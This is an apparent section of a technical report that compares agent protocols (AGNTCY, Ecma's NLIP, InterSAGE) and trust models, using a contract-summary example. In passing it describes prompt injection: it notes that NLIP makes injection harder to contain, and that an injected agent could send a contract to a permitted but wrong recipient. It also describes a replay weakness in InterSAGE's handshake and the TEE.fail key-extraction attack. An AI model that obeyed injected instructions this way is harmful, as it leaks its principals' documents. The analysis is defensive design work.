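Besides the permission rules and proposed A2A extension described earlier, AGNTCY offers a directory and an identity service. Cisco started the project and gave it to the Linux Foundation in July 2025. Its components work alongside A2A and MCP, so the summarising firm could list its A2A agent in AGNTCY's directory.

The firm would first describe the agent in a standard format, choosing its skills from a shared list. Shared categories make agents easier to compare than free text does, and give the firm less room to praise its own agent. The directory then uses a hash of the record as the record's address. Changing the record would change its address, so a client that asks for a particular record can detect tampering. Many servers hold records and share an index of where to find them, so no single company has to run the whole directory.

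A signature on the record shows who published it, but the publisher still chooses which skills to list.

The identity service issues badges, which are signed credentials that link an agent's identifier to a description of the agent. The identifier can be a DID or come from a login service the company already uses. A client checks the badge against the issuer's public key. The badge's value depends on who issued it. If the summarising firm issues the badge for its own agent, the client learns that the firm recognises the agent as its own. This helps expose impostors but doesn't give the client an independent opinion of the agent's work. A badge from an auditor that had tested the agent would provide one.

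AGNTCY's approval rules for tools protect only the company whose administrator sets them up. A client can't tell from the directory record whether the summarising firm has any such rules.

### Ecma's Natural Language Interaction Protocol

Ecma International, the standards body that maintains the JavaScript standard, approved the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025. The main NLIP document is ECMA-430. Others describe how to send NLIP messages over different kinds of connection, and ECMA-434 sets out security profiles.

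NLIP is an envelope for ordinary language. A message has a format, a more specific subformat and its content, and can contain further messages. A simplified request might look like this:

```json
{
  "format": "text",
  "subformat": "English",
  "content": "Summarise every clause of the attached contract.",
  "submessages": [
    { "format": "binary", "subformat": "pdf", "content": "..." }
  ]
}
```

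The designers wanted agents to work together without first agreeing on a detailed vocabulary. Each side's model translates the text into whatever its own systems need. If the summarising firm adds a new service, the planning agent can ask about it, and neither company has to update its software.

A drawback of NLIP is that it gives ordinary code less to check than A2A does. A2A gives each task an identifier and a fixed set of states, so software can reject an update that arrives after a task has ended. In an NLIP conversation, "the summary is finished" may be ordinary text with no state attached. The model also has to separate information from instructions in almost everything it receives, which makes prompt injection harder to contain.

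Encryption and logins can protect an NLIP connection and identify the caller, and companies can use the security profiles to decide which protections to apply. None of this shows whether the buyer approved the request or whether anyone supervises the agent that answers it, so companies would have to write their own rules for both.

### InterSAGE's four layers

InterSAGE, proposed in August 2026 by researchers at the DeepKernel Lab, would add trust checks to A2A, MCP and ANP without replacing them. Its two main new components are a Global Agent Registry, which vouches for agents, and a kernel, a separate program that runs beside each agent, holds its private key and signs on its behalf.

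**Identity.** The registry signs an identity card with the agent's identifier, its public key and an upper limit on what it may ever do. The card ties the agent to its developer, the code it runs, its operator and where it runs. The developer is identified by a signing key, the code by a hash, and the operator by a login through a service such as Google. An intruder who steals the operator's login therefore can't pass off different code as the original. The evidence for where the agent runs is weaker, because the registry only records what the platform's operator reports.

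**Discovery.** Every advertised skill needs a signed credential from whoever distributes it. Before dealing with an agent, a client checks that:

- the distributor's signature is valid
- the credential belongs to this agent
- the skill needs no permission that the agent lacks
- the credential is current

*InterSAGE* concludes that an agent cannot advertise capabilities it lacks. That is true only if "capability" means holding approved software. A distributor could sign a clause-summary skill that ignores every schedule at the back of a contract, and the skill would still pass all four checks.

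**Trust negotiation.** When two agents meet, their kernels verify each other's identity cards and work out what the session may do. They keep only the permissions that both agents have, and the receiving agent's own policy can narrow these further:

```text
planning agent may:       read documents, send messages, make payments
summarising agent may:    read documents, send messages, search case law
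both may:                 read documents, send messages
firm's policy allows:     read documents
this session may:         read documents
```

A mistake in the firm's policy can't grant more than the signed cards allow. But companies usually hire a specialist for something their own agents can't do. If the limit also covers the firm's own work during the session, its agent can't search case law for this client.

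**Accountability.** The kernel signs a log entry for every action and links each entry to the previous one. It also signs records of each agent's model usage, so a company can trace the cost of a job to the operator who started it.

### What InterSAGE has shown so far

The InterSAGE paper states that it proves the system's security properties, but it leaves formal proofs, speed measurements and attack tests for later work. Its arguments are informal. A table compares InterSAGE with seven other systems on thirteen features that follow InterSAGE's own four layers. The table shows which features the design includes but doesn't measure how well they would work.

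Formal checking is needed here because InterSAGE's description of how two agents verify each other seems to have a flaw. Usually, each side signs a random number that the other has just chosen, which proves that the signature is new. In InterSAGE, each side signs a number it chose itself, so an attacker could record the summarising agent's number and signature and send them to a different company that has never seen them. The numbers are meant to expire after 60 seconds, but the exchange as described includes no timestamp for the recipient to check.

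The two kernels then compute a shared secret from the two numbers and the two signatures, all of which have just crossed the network. InterSAGE's threat model assumes an attacker who can read network traffic, so that attacker could compute the secret too unless the exchange ran over an encrypted connection. Both problems look easy to fix, and the full specification may fix them.

The design also handles delegation less well between companies than within one. An agent can create a child agent with fewer permissions, and revoking the parent's card also revokes the child's. This would give a company the "stop everything" control that A2A lacks. But the child always inherits the parent's tenant (the customer account it belongs to), and InterSAGE does not allow delegation across tenants, so in the contract example the third firm's agent could not be a child of the summarising agent. The two would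 negotiate a separate session, and revoking the planning agent's card would not revoke the third firm's card.

Companies would have to trust several new parties. An attacker who stole the registry's signing key could create identities that everyone accepted, and the researchers call such a compromise catastrophic. The registry also has to check developers and operators properly. InterSAGE allows several registries to recognise one another, but leaves the rules for this to future work.

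The kernel has to keep the private key safe and refuse improper requests. The design offers three levels of protection, from an ordinary restricted file to a secure area of the processor. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an attack on such secure areas, TEE.fail, which extracted keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems using a device that costs less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is a greater concern when the operator is the party under suspicion. The summarising firm has physical access to its own servers or can choose who does.

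A sound kernel would also sign harmful actions that fall within an agent's permissions. If a prompt injection leads the summarising agent to send a contract to a permitted but wrong recipient, the log will record the action accurately. InterSAGE treats this as a model failure outside the protocol's scope.

### Six grounds for trusting an agent

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, distinguish six reasons that one agent might have to rely on another. They apply them to A2A, AP2 (the payment protocol) and ERC-8004 (the blockchain reputation standard). The table extends their definitions to the other protocols:

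| Ground for trust | In the contract example | Main weakness | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief: a signed credential | An auditor certifies the firm | The credential may outlast the good conduct | A2A (certificates and tokens), AP2, ERC-8004, MCP (tokens), ANP, AGNTCY, InterSAGE |
| Claim: the agent's own description | The firm's card lists "clause summaries" | Nobody has checked it | A2A, ERC-8004, MCP, ANP, AGNTCY, NLIP |
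| Proof: technical evidence of what happened | Secure hardware certifies which program ran | The program itself may be bad | AP2, ERC-8004, InterSAGE |
| Stake: money at risk | The firm loses a deposit if it cheats | Someone has to establish fault | ERC-8004 |
| Reputation: past ratings | Earlier customers rate the summaries | Ratings can be false, and newcomers have none | ERC-8004 |
| Constraint: limits on what the agent can do | The third firm can open only one schedule | An allowed action can still do harm | A2A, AP2, MCP, InterSAGE |

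Most of the protocols rely on credentials and claims. ERC-8004 specifies the most grounds for trust, but its ratings have proved easy to fake and its system of independent checks has barely started.

Hu and Rong credit A2A with constraint because companies can put its agents behind network controls and narrow permissions. The company deploying an agent sets those limits, so an A2A agent on the open internet may have none. Signing an agent card would not change A2A's place in the table because, as Hu and Rong point out, a signed claim can still be false.

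Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and they propose four levels at which the evidence required rises with the stakes. Claims and credentials could be enough for reading public information. Small, reversible payments would need signed instructions, a secure record and perhaps a small deposit. Actions with serious consequences would need technical proof, tight permissions and a deposit or insurance that matches the possible loss. Life-critical work would also need human approval and backup agents. Hu and Rong argue for these levels but do not test them.

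The scheme is hard to apply to contract summaries. A wrong notice period could cost the company a year's fees, which would put the job on the third level, but no cryptographic proof can show that a summary interprets clause 22 correctly. The company could demand a deposit instead, provided the two firms agreed in advance who would decide whether the summary was wrong. If a mistake could cost $50,000, a $500 deposit would cover only 1 per cent of the loss, while a $50,000 deposit would exclude most small firms, including accurate ones.

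Constraint is easier to apply because the company can impose it without knowing whether the firm is honest. Hu and Rong consider narrow, short-lived permissions essential for agents built on language models, whatever other evidence is available. The planning agent could send only the clauses it needs summarised, and the company could have a lawyer check any date before acting on it.

The last table compares the protocols on honesty (the first three rows), authority (the next three) and oversight (the last three). The InterSAGE column describes a design that nobody has yet tested in public.

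| | A2A | MCP | ANP | AGNTCY | NLIP | InterSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent | Checks the domain; signed card optional | Checks a remote server's domain | Checks control of the identifier | Checks the badge's signature | Depends on the security measures chosen | Checks a card signed by the registry |
| Whether advertised skills are real | Leaves out | Requires distrust of annotations from untrusted servers | Leaves out | Standardises skill names; leaves out testing | Leaves out | Checks who issued the skill; leaves out its quality |
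| Whether the result is right | Leaves out | Recommends checking the format | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Who is calling | Checks a login if the card requires one | Login optional; checks that a token is for this server | Checks a signature | Checks a badge, if used | Depends on the security measures chosen | Checks both agents' cards |
| Whether the principal allowed this task | Leaves out | Checks general permissions in a token | Optional key for a person's approval | Checks standing rules for each tool | Leaves out | Checks standing limits |
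| How authority passes to the next agent | Recommends sending credentials directly | Forbids passing on a token | Leaves out | Proposes an A2A extension | Leaves out | Narrows it, within one tenant |
| A person's approval of risky actions | Optional pause | Recommends | Optional | Optional for each tool | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Stopping agents further down the chain | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Revokes their permissions, within one tenant |
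| A record that exposes tampering | Recommends logs, without this protection | Recommends logs, without this protection | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Requires a signed log |
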